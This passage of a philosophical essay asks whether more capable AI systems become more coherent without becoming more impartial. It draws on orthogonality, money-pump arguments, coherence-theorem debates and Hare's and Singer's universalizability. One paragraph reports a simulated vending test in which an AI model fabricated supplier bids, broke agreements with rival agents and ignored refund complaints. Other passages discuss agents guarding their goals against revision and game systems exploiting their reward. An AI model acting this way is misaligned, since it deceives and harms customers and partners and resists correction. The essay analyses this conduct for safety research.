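# Does capability bring consistency without impartiality? Coherence norms and impartiality norms in AI systems

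## The claim and the terms needed to assess it

Some standards of reasoning, such as not contradicting oneself, seem to help with almost any task, while others, such as giving a stranger's interests the same weight as one's own, seem to help with few. Some writers on AI safety suggest that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will therefore become more consistent, but no fairer, as they become more capable, and that any fairness they show is a pattern they learned from human writing.

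Two imaginary agents show the difference between lacking consistency and lacking impartiality. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, described an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It drives in circles, using up time and energy without improving its position by its own standards. The other agent is Robbie, a robot in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the passage in his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*. Robbie attends only to the preferences of its owner, Harriet. If Harriet cares nothing for other people, Robbie may steal from online bank accounts on her behalf. Even if someone prevents the outright crimes, Robbie will push in at the checkout and find many other legal ways to benefit her at other people's expense. Nothing is wrong with Robbie's planning, and a cleverer Robbie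 would be worse for everyone else.

Discussions of agents like Robbie usually start from the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's (2012) claim in *The Superintelligent Will* that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. By "intelligence" he means something like instrumental rationality, that is, skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A final goal, or final end, is something an agent pursues for its own sake.

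The thesis depends heavily on that definition of intelligence. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a hedonist who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this indifference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the thesis is only about planning, and the man could still be an excellent planner.

Stuart Armstrong defends the thesis in *General purpose intelligence* but concedes that it is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent that had it. His narrower version is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goals, as long as the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

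Both versions of the orthogonality thesis are claims about which agents could exist. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that giving an agent a chosen goal is easy in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people slide from the modest claim about possibility to a much stronger one about the AI systems we are likely to get. The claim that capability brings consistency without impartiality is of the stronger kind, because it concerns what training tends to produce. Orthogonality could be true even if every system anyone trains turned out to be impartial, so this stronger claim needs its own argument.

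### Coherence, impartiality and revisable ends

A coherence norm is a standard for how an agent's attitudes fit together. The agent that drives in circles violates one such norm. Another is means-end coherence, which requires an agent either to intend what it believes necessary for an end it intends or to give up the end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), an agent violates this norm when it intends an end, believes that it will achieve the end only if it now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means.

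The details matter when testing for incoherence, because what looks like a failure to fit means to ends may only be a different plan. A woman who intends to go to Alaska and refuses to fly is not incoherent if she plans to go by sea. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth must intend to use her instruments, but she need not intend the pain she knows it will cause. A student who intends to earn a doctorate need not intend today to submit the final paperwork, which can wait until the dissertation is written.

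An agent can be coherent even if its ends are bad. The same encyclopedia entry describes a madman who wants above all to set off a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. He is coherent in intending to press the button, but theories of practical reason differ on whether he has any reason to.

An impartiality norm gives the same weight to the same interest, no matter whose it is. If Robbie followed one, it would not take the stranger's place in the queue, because ten minutes of the stranger's time would count as much as ten minutes of Harriet's. The formal counterpart is anonymity, the condition that swapping which person gets which outcome does not change the ranking of the outcomes. For example, giving Harriet ten units and the stranger two ranks equally with giving Harriet two and the stranger ten. Satisfying anonymity does not make an agent good, since an agent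 that gave everyone's interests zero weight would also satisfy it. Some philosophers doubt that impartiality is separate from coherence, because they think consistent judgement already involves universalizability, the requirement that a judgement about one case extend to every case with the same relevant features.

Revisability of ends is the standard that an agent's final ends should be open to criticism and should change if the criticism succeeds. Suppose someone points out to Parfit's hedonist that "Tuesday" is only a name in the calendar and that pain hurts just as much on that day. If he accepts the point, the standard requires him to stop preferring great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Revising ends is different from revising plans, which agents do routinely when they learn new facts. Revisability does not guarantee impartiality, since an agent might listen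 to every criticism and still end up caring mostly about its owner.

### Where training could reward a norm

Developers train a language model in several stages, which in practice they may mix and repeat.

The developer first trains the model to predict text, adjusting its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to whatever comes next in a very large body of writing. At this stage, training reinforces a norm only to the extent that it helps the model predict what people wrote. The text includes arguments for treating people equally, and the model learns to continue them. It also includes sales pitches, wartime propaganda and forum posts that contradict themselves halfway through, which a model that could only produce fair and consistent prose would predict badly.

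Developers can also train a model on human preferences or written principles. People compare pairs of answers, or another model compares them using a list of principles, and the developer trains the model towards the preferred answers. The developer can reward any norm this way, including impartiality, for instance by having raters mark down answers that favour one nationality over another. But the training rewards answers that raters approve of, and a model can earn that approval either by following the norm or by sounding as if it does.

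In reinforcement learning on tasks, the model attempts a problem, a checker scores the attempt, and the developer reinforces whatever led to success. The checker may run a program against a set of tests or compare a final answer with the known one. This kind of training produces reasoning models, which work through a long chain of thought before answering. It can reward coherence even if nobody intends it to, because a proof that contradicts itself fails, and so does a plan that lacks a necessary step. A program's score doesn't depend on whose interests the program serves, unless somebody has written a test for that.

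Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, takes reinforcement learning as some support for the orthogonality thesis. He argues that developers can train a system to excel at maximising more or less any reward function, even one as trivial as the score in a video game. Some game-playing systems have found exploits that let them collect points by moving in circles indefinitely. But Dung allows that developers may not be able to train wide competence at complex real-world tasks with just any reward, in which case capability would put some limits on ends. He also finds it harder to say what final goal a system would have if it were trained in some other way. This second reservation seems to matter more for language models, which are first trained to predict text, than for a game-playing program.

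### The argument in four premises

With these terms the claim becomes an argument:

1. Coherence norms improve performance on tasks, so training for capability selects for them.
2. Impartiality and revisability of ends do not improve performance, so training for capability does not select for them.
3. A model therefore has impartiality and revisability only from human text.
4. A norm that a model has only from text guides its action less reliably, and is easier to lose, than a norm that training for capability selected.

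If all four are true, more capable systems will be more coherent and will not be dependably more impartial.

*AGI Ruin*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a claim close to the first half of this. When a system has a wrong belief, he writes, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", and training corrects the belief. A utility function, which scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them, gets no such correction. Many different utility functions are stable when the agent reflects on them, and a system can do well on every training case with goals that differ from the intended ones elsewhere. But Yudkowsky contrasts beliefs with goals, and the coherence of preferences does not fit neatly into either category, so Premise 1 goes further than he does here.

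Omohundro argues for that extra step. Rivals gain by finding an agent's irrationalities and exploiting them to take its money (philosophers call this a money pump), so markets and natural selection tend to remove the irrationalities. He says this pressure applies only to weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. Training plausibly has a similar limit, since it corrects the incoherence that loses points on the training tasks and may leave the rest. Evidence on premise 1 therefore comes from formal results on what an incoherent agent can lose, and from measurements of whether more capable models have become more coherent.

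Premise 2 faces a challenge from the philosopher Peter Railton, whose view Dung reports. Railton suggests that the capacities to respond to ethically relevant features and to features that bear on what is true may have a common source, and he points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, a developer could not easily remove the ethical capacity without damaging general problem-solving. Impartiality might then develop along with capability even if it never improved performance by itself. Defending the premise therefore requires ruling out this indirect link as well as a direct benefit to performance.

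Agents that deal with one another may also benefit directly from cooperating. A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Suppose that two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting brings more whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way get 1 each instead of 3. If they meet repeatedly, defecting may no longer bring more. In a related objection to Russell, Hanson argues that once most people own a robot like Robbie, the other robots will watch for cheating and coordinate to discourage it. That may well keep Robbie in its place in the queue, but it would not make Robbie impartial, because a robot that behaves well only to avoid punishment still gives all the weight to Harriet.

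Premise 2 may be too cautious about revisability. Bostrom argues that an agent normally has an instrumental reason to protect its final goals, since a future self with different goals would do less to achieve its current ones. Training might therefore select against revisability, not merely fail to select for it. Most of the evidence on premise 2 is theoretical, from philosophy and game theory, but some comes from studies of whether more intelligent people are fairer.

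Raters can deliberately reward impartial answers in the preference stage, which poses a difficulty for premise 3. The premise is defensible only if "text" covers all human judgements, including ratings and written principles, as opposed to success at a task. Even on that reading, how much impartiality a model acquires depends on what its developer wants to sell. Russell himself says, in a passage that Hanson quotes, that no one would buy a uniformly altruistic robot and that Robbie will need some loyalty to Harriet in particular. Researchers can test premise 3 by comparing one model at successive stages of training, or by comparing the impartial judgements of weaker and stronger models.

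Premise 4 does not follow from the other three. People learn most of their manners from other people, and many keep them even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, so a norm's outside origin does not determine how firmly it holds. The useful experiments either put a model at a disadvantage for following a norm, or train the model further on something else and measure how much of the norm remains.

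### Three ways of having a norm

A model can "have" a norm in different senses. It may be able to state the norm, answering yes and giving reasons when asked whether strangers' interests count equally. It may apply the norm when asked, so that its verdict on who should get the last hospital bed stays the same when the experimenter swaps the patients' names. Or it may follow the norm when doing so requires a sacrifice, as when it gives up part of another goal, unprompted, to avoid wronging a third party.

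Dung's main argument is that a superintelligence might give the best available answers to questions about what it ought to do, and write excellent ethics papers, yet have no motive to act on any of it. An agent may likewise be able to reconsider its goals but have no motive to change them. Some philosophers reply that a sincere moral judgement always brings motivation with it. Dung answers that, on their view, a machine that says killing is wrong and then kills never made a sincere moral judgement, but that this "is not comforting" because the machine's behaviour is the same under either description.

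TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a more everyday case, in which the company Andon Labs had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 run vending machines for a simulated year in competition with other agents. The model reached a record average balance while fabricating supplier bids, breaking cooperative agreements with its rivals and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. These are lapses of honesty and promise-keeping more than of impartiality, and a simulation with profit as the goal is weak evidence about live deployments. But refunds cost money in the simulation, so it showed behavior that a questionnaire about how to treat customers would have missed.

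Coherence norms come in the same three forms. A model can explain why circular preferences are a mistake and still have them. Any comparison between the two kinds of norm therefore has to use the same form of each. It would be unfair to compare a model's coherence in action with its impartiality in conversation, or the other way round. Questionnaires mostly show which norms a model can state, and judgement tasks with swapped names or roles show which it can apply. Only choices with something at stake, such as moves in a social dilemma, directly test the part of premise 4 about action.

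## What formal arguments show about the cost of incoherence

The best-known support for premise 1, that coherence norms improve performance, is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap an item for one it prefers. If it starts with C, a trader can offer it B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar, and finally C for A and a dollar. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with C again, 3 dollars poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

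Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy, because another available strategy would have left the agent better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none. Here the better strategy was to refuse every trade. Yudkowsky makes the same money-pump argument with pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), and points out that the argument gives no reason to favour one topping over another. Any of the six possible strict rankings of three toppings would stop the losses.

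Agents can waste things in less obvious ways. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She swaps the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. However much she likes oranges, she has lost 3 apples for nothing, because she bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for less.

The same reasoning applies to a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by moving the money. To avoid such mistakes, he has to act as if he put a single price on a life, even if he never thinks of a figure.

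### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem proves

The usual formal account of coherent preferences consists of four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They apply to preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
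- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers some chance of A to the same chance of B, as long as the rest of the lottery is the same.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if someone could assign a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a lottery with an even chance of utility 10 or −4 has an expected utility of 3.

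The numbers in the theorem represent preferences that the agent already has. The agent need not calculate with these numbers or contain them anywhere. The theorem also does not imply that an agent loses anything by breaking an axiom. Showing such a loss requires a further argument for each axiom, such as a money pump.

Yudkowsky gives an argument for independence, using a slightly adapted version of the Allais paradox, an experiment on choice. Most people prefer a certain 1 million dollars to a 90% chance of 5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of 5 million to a 50% chance of 1 million. No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference means that the utility of 1 million is more than 0.9 times the utility of 5 million. Halving both sides shows that 0.5 times the utility of 1 million is more than 0.45 times the utility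 of 5 million, which contradicts the second preference.

Yudkowsky imagines extracting money from someone with these preferences by using a switch that selects either the certain million or the 90% gamble, and a coin flip that decides whether the person gets to play. Before the flip, the options amount to a 50% chance and a 45% chance. The person prefers the 45% chance, so they pay a cent to move the switch to the gamble. If the coin lets them play, they now prefer the certain million and pay another cent to move the switch back. The switch is then where it started, and they have lost two cents. But someone who foresaw the second payment would have had no reason to make the first, so the scheme works only on people who don't look ahead.

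Continuity is harder to defend by showing that violating it guarantees a loss. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reports that nobody has produced a trade that shows this. The closest example is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on without end. That is odd, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent avoids a risk by paying.

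### The dispute over coherence theorems

Yudkowsky treats these examples as instances of a general pattern. He argues that if an agent's behavior can't be described by consistent probabilities and utilities, the agent must be pursuing dominated strategies, and so defeating its own purposes somewhere. He calls his demonstrations intuitive arguments, not proofs, and grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. But people might be unable to spot a powerful machine's remaining lapses, he says, in which case it would still look coherent to them.

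Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), sets out the argument about AI in three steps. The first premise is that theorems show an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The second is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies. The conclusion is that it will be possible to represent these agents as maximising expected utility.

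Thornley objects that no such theorem exists. He reviews the results that writers on AI safety usually cite. The von Neumann-Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker-Jeffrey theorems show only that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility. "Dutch book" arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. For example, an agent that thinks a coin has a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails will trade an apple for a bet that pays 0.8 of an apple on either result, because it values the bet at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples.

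The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that incoherence makes an agent worse off. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every circumstance a positive probability. But the proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that they are.

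Money-pump arguments have assumptions of their own. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book (2022) uses them to defend the axioms, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If completeness fails, those arguments no longer support the other three axioms.

Thornley's case against completeness begins with a person choosing between a Fabergé egg (A) and her long-lost wedding album (B). She has no preference between them. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg (A+) would make her choose the egg, but she may well still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. She prefers A+ to A but cannot rank B against either. No utilities could represent this, since B would need the same number as both A and A+, while A+ would need a higher number than A.

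A trader might try to exploit her. If she holds A+ and he offers B, she may accept, because she does not prefer what she has. If he then offers A for B, she may accept again. She now has the egg without the dollar. But her preferences didn't force her to make either swap. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Under this policy, she refuses A after giving up A+, and keeps B. She loses nothing by her own standards when she refuses, because she doesn't prefer A to B.

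He proves that the policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can work backwards from later choices to earlier ones. If the agent doesn't know what is coming, he says, a loss may be due to its ignorance rather than its preferences.

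The AI safety researcher John Wentworth had proposed that such an agent trade only for things it strictly prefers to what it holds. This rule also blocks the trader above, but it works less well because the agent can miss a gain. If the agent starts with A and could swap it for B and then B for A+, it refuses the first swap because it doesn't strictly prefer B to A, so it never gets A+.

### Replies to Thornley

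Much of the argument in the comments on Thornley's post was about its title. The commenter habryka replied that the cited results are real theorems and obviously concern coherence. He also doubted that anyone believed advanced AI must maximise expected utility in every respect, since a system could violate an axiom in a case that never comes up. Thornley answered that he was attacking the weaker claim that every agent without expected-utility preferences would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

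habryka asked for an example of a powerful, economically useful system that had incomplete preferences and didn't seem foolish. Another commenter offered three: a system for which complete preferences would take too much computation, one that learns incomplete values from people, and one that does nothing in situations unlike its training.

Yudkowsky argued that if an agent can't rank two goods, an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump. Thornley's policy blocks this. Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's examples to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing, and said that an agent can also be dominated by passing up free money. An agent that avoided losses only by never trading would be useless. But incomplete preferences don't have to make an agent passive. As another commenter pointed out, someone who can't rank an apple against a banana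 can still accept the banana when it comes with $10,000.

Charlie Steiner argued that the gap in the preferences of Thornley's agent is only internal, because an agent that sticks to its past choices comes to behave as if its preferences were complete. Lucius Bushnaq agreed, saying that decision theory is about what agents do, not how they represent it. Thornley replied with the example of an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. The agent wastes its money if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about the sequence of trades. Decision theory predicts nothing until we specify what the preferences are about, and we can't infer that from a list of trades.

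Thornley conceded most in an exchange with a commenter about an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but can't rank A against C. Offered A or C, the agent might take C, pay a cent to move up to B, and pay another to move up to A. It ends two cents poorer than if it had taken A at once. Thornley replied that an agent that foresees these trades will take A immediately. The commenter answered that such an agent would pay a cent for A at the start to avoid facing the later offers. Thornley admitted that this looks irrational, though he denied that it is dominated. He also said he had become less sure that advanced AI would know its trades in advance. If it doesn't, there may be a reason to expect transitive preferences after all.

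He also conceded that his original policy can be too strict after bad luck. Suppose an agent turns down X for a gamble that looks better, and the gamble goes badly. The policy would forbid the agent to accept a slightly worse version of X, even if that would improve on what it now has. So he restricted the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

Thornley seems to be right about the theorems. None of the replies shows that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid losses. But his agent avoids losses by remembering what it has turned down and planning around later offers, and another commenter noted that this memory has a drawback. The policy is itself a demanding standard of consistency over time. His argument therefore weakens the idea that advanced AI must have a utility function more than it weakens premise 1, which requires only that coherence norms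 improve performance.

### Can any behaviour count as coherent?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem, which *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is directed at a goal. An agent can therefore maximise a utility function without pursuing anything people would recognise as a goal. For example, a creature twitching on the ground maximises the function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else.

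Even an agent caught in a money pump can be described as maximising expected utility. In a version by Bales, an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent might value a banana most at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. Bales concludes that "this agent maximises expected utility" is uninformative until someone adds a substantive claim about what the agent values.

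Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour but argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely, because an agent's coherence depends on the preferences it really has, not on those an observer could invent for it. In her example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, then takes a 1-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays 6 dollars for a membership that excludes the classes the upgrade was for. If the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and to keep their money, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this series of purchases.

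Grace also expects such changes to be small. An agent willing to trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. On her account, the agent becomes a more efficient version of what it already was. If she is right, pressure to become coherent would not make a selfish agent less selfish.

She describes three ways the pressure could act. An agent might correct itself, its makers or a selection process might favour coherent agents, or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans still exhibit the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years.

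AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021, written mainly by Grace) lists conditions for an incoherent agent to correct itself. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence, risk losing enough to bother with it, respond by becoming coherent rather than by deciding that losing money is fine, and be able to change its own preferences. The page adds that, for all anyone knows, the pressure to become coherent acts "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

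Training removes some of these obstacles because the developer's algorithm changes the model, so the model doesn't have to detect its own incoherence. But the incoherence still has to lower the model's score for training to correct it.

### When coherence pays

Bales asks whether artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with cognitive abilities at least roughly comparable to a human's, would avoid exploitation altogether. He doubts it, partly because successful institutions don't. Many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences can be consistent, but the majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which is a cycle. Boards still vote, presumably because traders rarely get a chance to exploit such cycles or because voting has other advantages.

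He gives two reasons to think that full immunity would bring limited benefits. First, immunity helps only against trades that someone will actually offer, and to offer them an exploiter needs to know the agent's preferences and have access to the right goods. Second, most exploitation works by other means. Fraudsters use false information and investors use superior knowledge, and an agent that satisfied all four axioms would still be vulnerable to both.

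Immunity also has drawbacks. Effort spent making preferences coherent is unavailable for other tasks, such as understanding the stock market. Maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable for an agent that describes the world in enough detail, although the agent can use approximations. And if a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A trains a successor without this cycle, the successor might pay to exchange C for A, which the original system considers a change for the worse.

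Bales reaches a weaker conclusion, that advanced AI will be under some pressure to approximate an agent that no one can exploit. This pressure would apply mainly in situations the AI meets often, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk.

Coherence norms therefore differ in how much they benefit an agent. Means-end coherence matters for nearly every task, even when there is no trader to exploit the agent. A model that is supposed to repair a program, and knows which file contains the fault, fails if it never edits that file. An agent can also satisfy the norm by giving up the end, but an abandoned repair fails the check. Training on tasks thus rewards taking the means and penalises giving up the end.

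Inconsistencies between an agent's preferences in different tasks can be hard to detect. Suppose a shopping assistant values an hour of its user's time at 20 dollars when booking flights and 60 dollars when ordering groceries. It picks a flight that takes an hour longer because the ticket is 25 dollars cheaper. Later it pays 50 dollars for a delivery that saves an hour. The user has lost 25 dollars and gained no time. Each purchase looks sensible by itself, so a developer who scored them separately would find nothing to correct. The mistake would show up only in a task that included both purchases, or if somebody noticed and exploited the two prices.

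Formal arguments support Premise 1 well for means-end coherence and for consistency within a single task. Their support for consistency across tasks is conditional. Developers who train models on long projects, where early and late decisions draw on the same budget, plausibly reward consistency across tasks more than developers who train on short problems. Finding out how far language models have become more consistent as they improved requires measurement.

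### What the arguments leave free

These pressures toward coherence affect how an agent pursues its ends but don't determine what those ends are. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky writes that coherence doesn't settle whether someone should value their own happiness more than another person's. He treats the view that all lives count equally as a separate philosophy, utilitarianism.

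His example of a hospital administrator, Robert, shows how much freedom coherence leaves in valuing lives. Robert might value a 10-year-old's life as much as the lives of five 70-year-olds. He could then move money from a programme that saves eight old people to one that saves two children, and be coherent. He becomes incoherent only if he also gives up one child to save two old people elsewhere. If he did that for both children, he would save four old people where he could have saved eight. A fixed exchange rate between old and young prevents this loss, whether the rate is five to one or one to one. Robert could even use one rate for girls and another for boys and still be coherent.

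The economist John Harsanyi argued that coherence comes closer to impartiality when combined with assumptions about how a group's preferences depend on those of its members, but money pumps don't supply those assumptions. Robbie, the robot that serves only Harriet, could give a stranger's time a tenth of the weight it gives hers, or no weight at all. A trader could exploit Robbie only if that weight changed from one deal to the next, and raising it to equal Harriet's would protect Robbie no better than fixing it at zero.

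## Whether consistency already requires impartiality

Premise 2, that training for capability does not select for impartiality, would be false if impartiality were a form of consistency. An agent that became fully consistent would then have to become impartial too, and a sufficiently capable Robbie would give the stranger's ten minutes the same weight as Harriet's. Several well-known moral philosophers have argued for something like this.

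Their arguments are easier to judge if we separate three requirements, listed here from weakest to strongest.

- **Like cases alike.** An agent must judge two cases the same way if they share all relevant features. This is universalizability in its plainest form. A teacher who gives an A to one essay and a B to an identical one must point to some difference, such as a missed deadline, or change a mark.
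- **No names.** An agent's principles must not mention particular individuals, whether by name or with words like "I" and "my". "Borrowers should repay their lenders" passes, and "Everyone should repay Harriet" fails.
- **Equal weight.** Equal interests count equally, whoever has them. This is the impartiality norm.

An agent can treat like cases alike and still be partial if it counts "being Harriet" as a relevant feature. The no-names requirement rules this out, but it still allows principles so narrow that they apply to hardly anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives the example of "Always give true evidence on oath", which is more specific than "Always tell the truth" but just as universal, because neither rule refers to an individual.

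Robbie breaks the no-names requirement, since its preferences refer essentially to Harriet, even though those preferences can be perfectly coherent.

An egoist who says that everyone should pursue their own interests is a useful test for the philosophers' arguments. This principle contains no names and applies to strangers exactly as it does to the speaker. But under it, each person should give other people's interests no weight, except where helping them serves their own. If impartiality were a form of consistency, this position would have to contain a contradiction.

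### Hare's debtor

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare held that universalizability is part of the meaning of moral words. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) he imagines that A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The law lets creditors collect by having their debtors put in prison, and B is thinking of doing this to A. LeMasters, in *Hare on Universalizability*, sets out the argument, which runs as follows:

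1. B says, "I ought to put A into prison, because he will not pay me."
2. "Ought" is universalizable, so B must accept that anyone in his position ought to imprison a debtor who doesn't pay.
3. C is in that position towards B, so B must accept that C ought to imprison him.
4. "Ought" is also prescriptive, which means that to say sincerely that someone ought to do a thing is to call for it to happen. B must therefore accept "Let C put me into prison."
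5. B does not accept this, so he has to withdraw his original judgement.

The argument works just as well if B owes no one money and only imagines the roles reversed, so it doesn't depend on any fear of what C might do. But it does rely on B's dislike of prison and his willingness to imagine being in A's place. It also only rules out a judgement B might make, without telling him what he ought to do instead.

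B wants A in prison and himself out of it, and these wishes are consistent because he can have both. He becomes inconsistent only when he says "ought" in Hare's sense. According to the encyclopedia entry, Hare may have no reply to a B who just resolves to have A jailed and never claims that he ought to. Hare accepted that his argument could not force anyone to make moral judgements. An AI system could likewise plan and carry out a task without making moral judgements.

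Kant's test for principles of action leaves a similar gap. Suppose a man borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. If everyone did this, lenders would stop believing such promises and his plan would fail. But most people keep their promises, so the plan works. The Kant scholar Korsgaard points out that a contradiction in the universalized principle does not prove a contradiction in the agent's own principle. She adds that Kant was not claiming that immoral conduct is contradictory.

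Hare's argument causes some trouble for the universal egoist. If B thinks everyone ought to pursue their own interests, and it is in C's interest to imprison B, then B has to say "Let C put me into prison." The egoist can escape by using "ought" without calling for the act to be done. A chess player may think that her opponent ought to take her bishop while hoping that he overlooks the move. In the same way, B can say that C ought to imprison him, given C's interests, and then do his best to stop C. Hare replied that someone who talks like this isn't making a moral judgement. The egoist can accept that, because his plans and preferences are no less consistent if his judgements aren't moral ones.

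Alasdair MacIntyre doubted that universalizability is part of the logic of morality. He used Sartre's example of a French student in the Second World War who must choose between joining de Gaulle's forces and staying with his mother. The student may decide that he ought to go, yet refuse to blame someone in the same position who stays. MacIntyre thought Hare had mistaken a liberal political ideal, that the same standard should apply to everyone, for a rule of language. LeMasters replies that moral judgements rest on the descriptive features of a case, so they must extend to any case with the same features, and that MacIntyre never disputes this argument. If LeMasters is right, Hare has secured the requirement to treat like cases alike, which the egoist already meets.

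### The fanatic

Hare recognised that some people could pass his test and still imprison A. A fanatic might be so committed to the principle that defaulters belong in prison that he would willingly let C imprison him too. His principle contains no names and he makes no exception for himself, but he gives no weight to anyone's interests, including his own, when they conflict with his ideal.

In 1963 Hare had no argument that could persuade such a person, though he thought vividly imagining A's situation would change many people's minds. LeMasters accepts that even Nazis could use Hare's logic if they were willing to be treated the same way.

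Hare later tried to close this gap, most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). Suppose the fanatic's preference that defaulters be imprisoned has a strength of 5, and A's preference to stay free has a strength of 8. Hare claimed that the fanatic cannot fully imagine being A without acquiring an equally strong preference to stay free if he were in A's position. The fanatic must then weigh two preferences of his own, and the stronger one favors leaving A free. Applied to everyone a decision affects, this method gives equal weight to preferences of equal strength, so Hare arrived at a kind of utilitarianism.

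The argument now depends on the step from knowing how much A wants something to wanting it just as much for oneself in A's place. Hare thought this step followed partly from the meaning of "I". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether he can prove that the logic of "ought" and "I" leads there. The reference entry *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)* adds that fanaticism remains an option if what he supposed was a conceptual truth is not one. A poker player can work out how much her opponent wants to win without forming any wish about what should happen if they changed places. Predicting what people want is a capability that helps with many tasks, including manipulation. The player's case suggests that an agent can have this capability without the preference Hare expects to come with it.

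### Singer's argument from public justification

Peter Singer studied with Hare at Oxford, but came to think that a rule in the grammar of moral language "wasn't really enough", as he told Sean Carroll in a podcast interview. Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) starts instead from people's need to justify their conduct to a group.

Singer imagines an early human who says that she may take nuts other members of the tribe have gathered, but that nobody may take hers. When the others ask why the two cases differ, "because it benefits me" won't persuade them. A warrior might say that his skill in fighting entitles him to a bigger share. That reason would also apply to anyone who fights as well as he does, and it would no longer apply to him if his skill declined. Singer concludes that a justification offered to the whole group has to be disinterested, at least in form.

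So far, the requirements are to treat like cases alike and to state principles without naming particular people. Singer then extends disinterestedness into the principle that an ethical decision gives equal weight to the interests of everyone it affects. In his example, he has arranged to have dinner with three friends when his father phones to say he is ill in bed. Singer imagines being each of the people involved, and counts his own enjoyment without giving it extra weight. His father's disappointment would outweigh the regrets of all three friends and his own loss of a pleasant evening, so he should visit his father.

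Singer discusses the universal egoist directly, and concedes that the position is disinterested and "not self-contradictory". His objection is that it is potentially disastrous, and that a group of rational beings has no reason to adopt it. He considers what the egoist might say in its defence:

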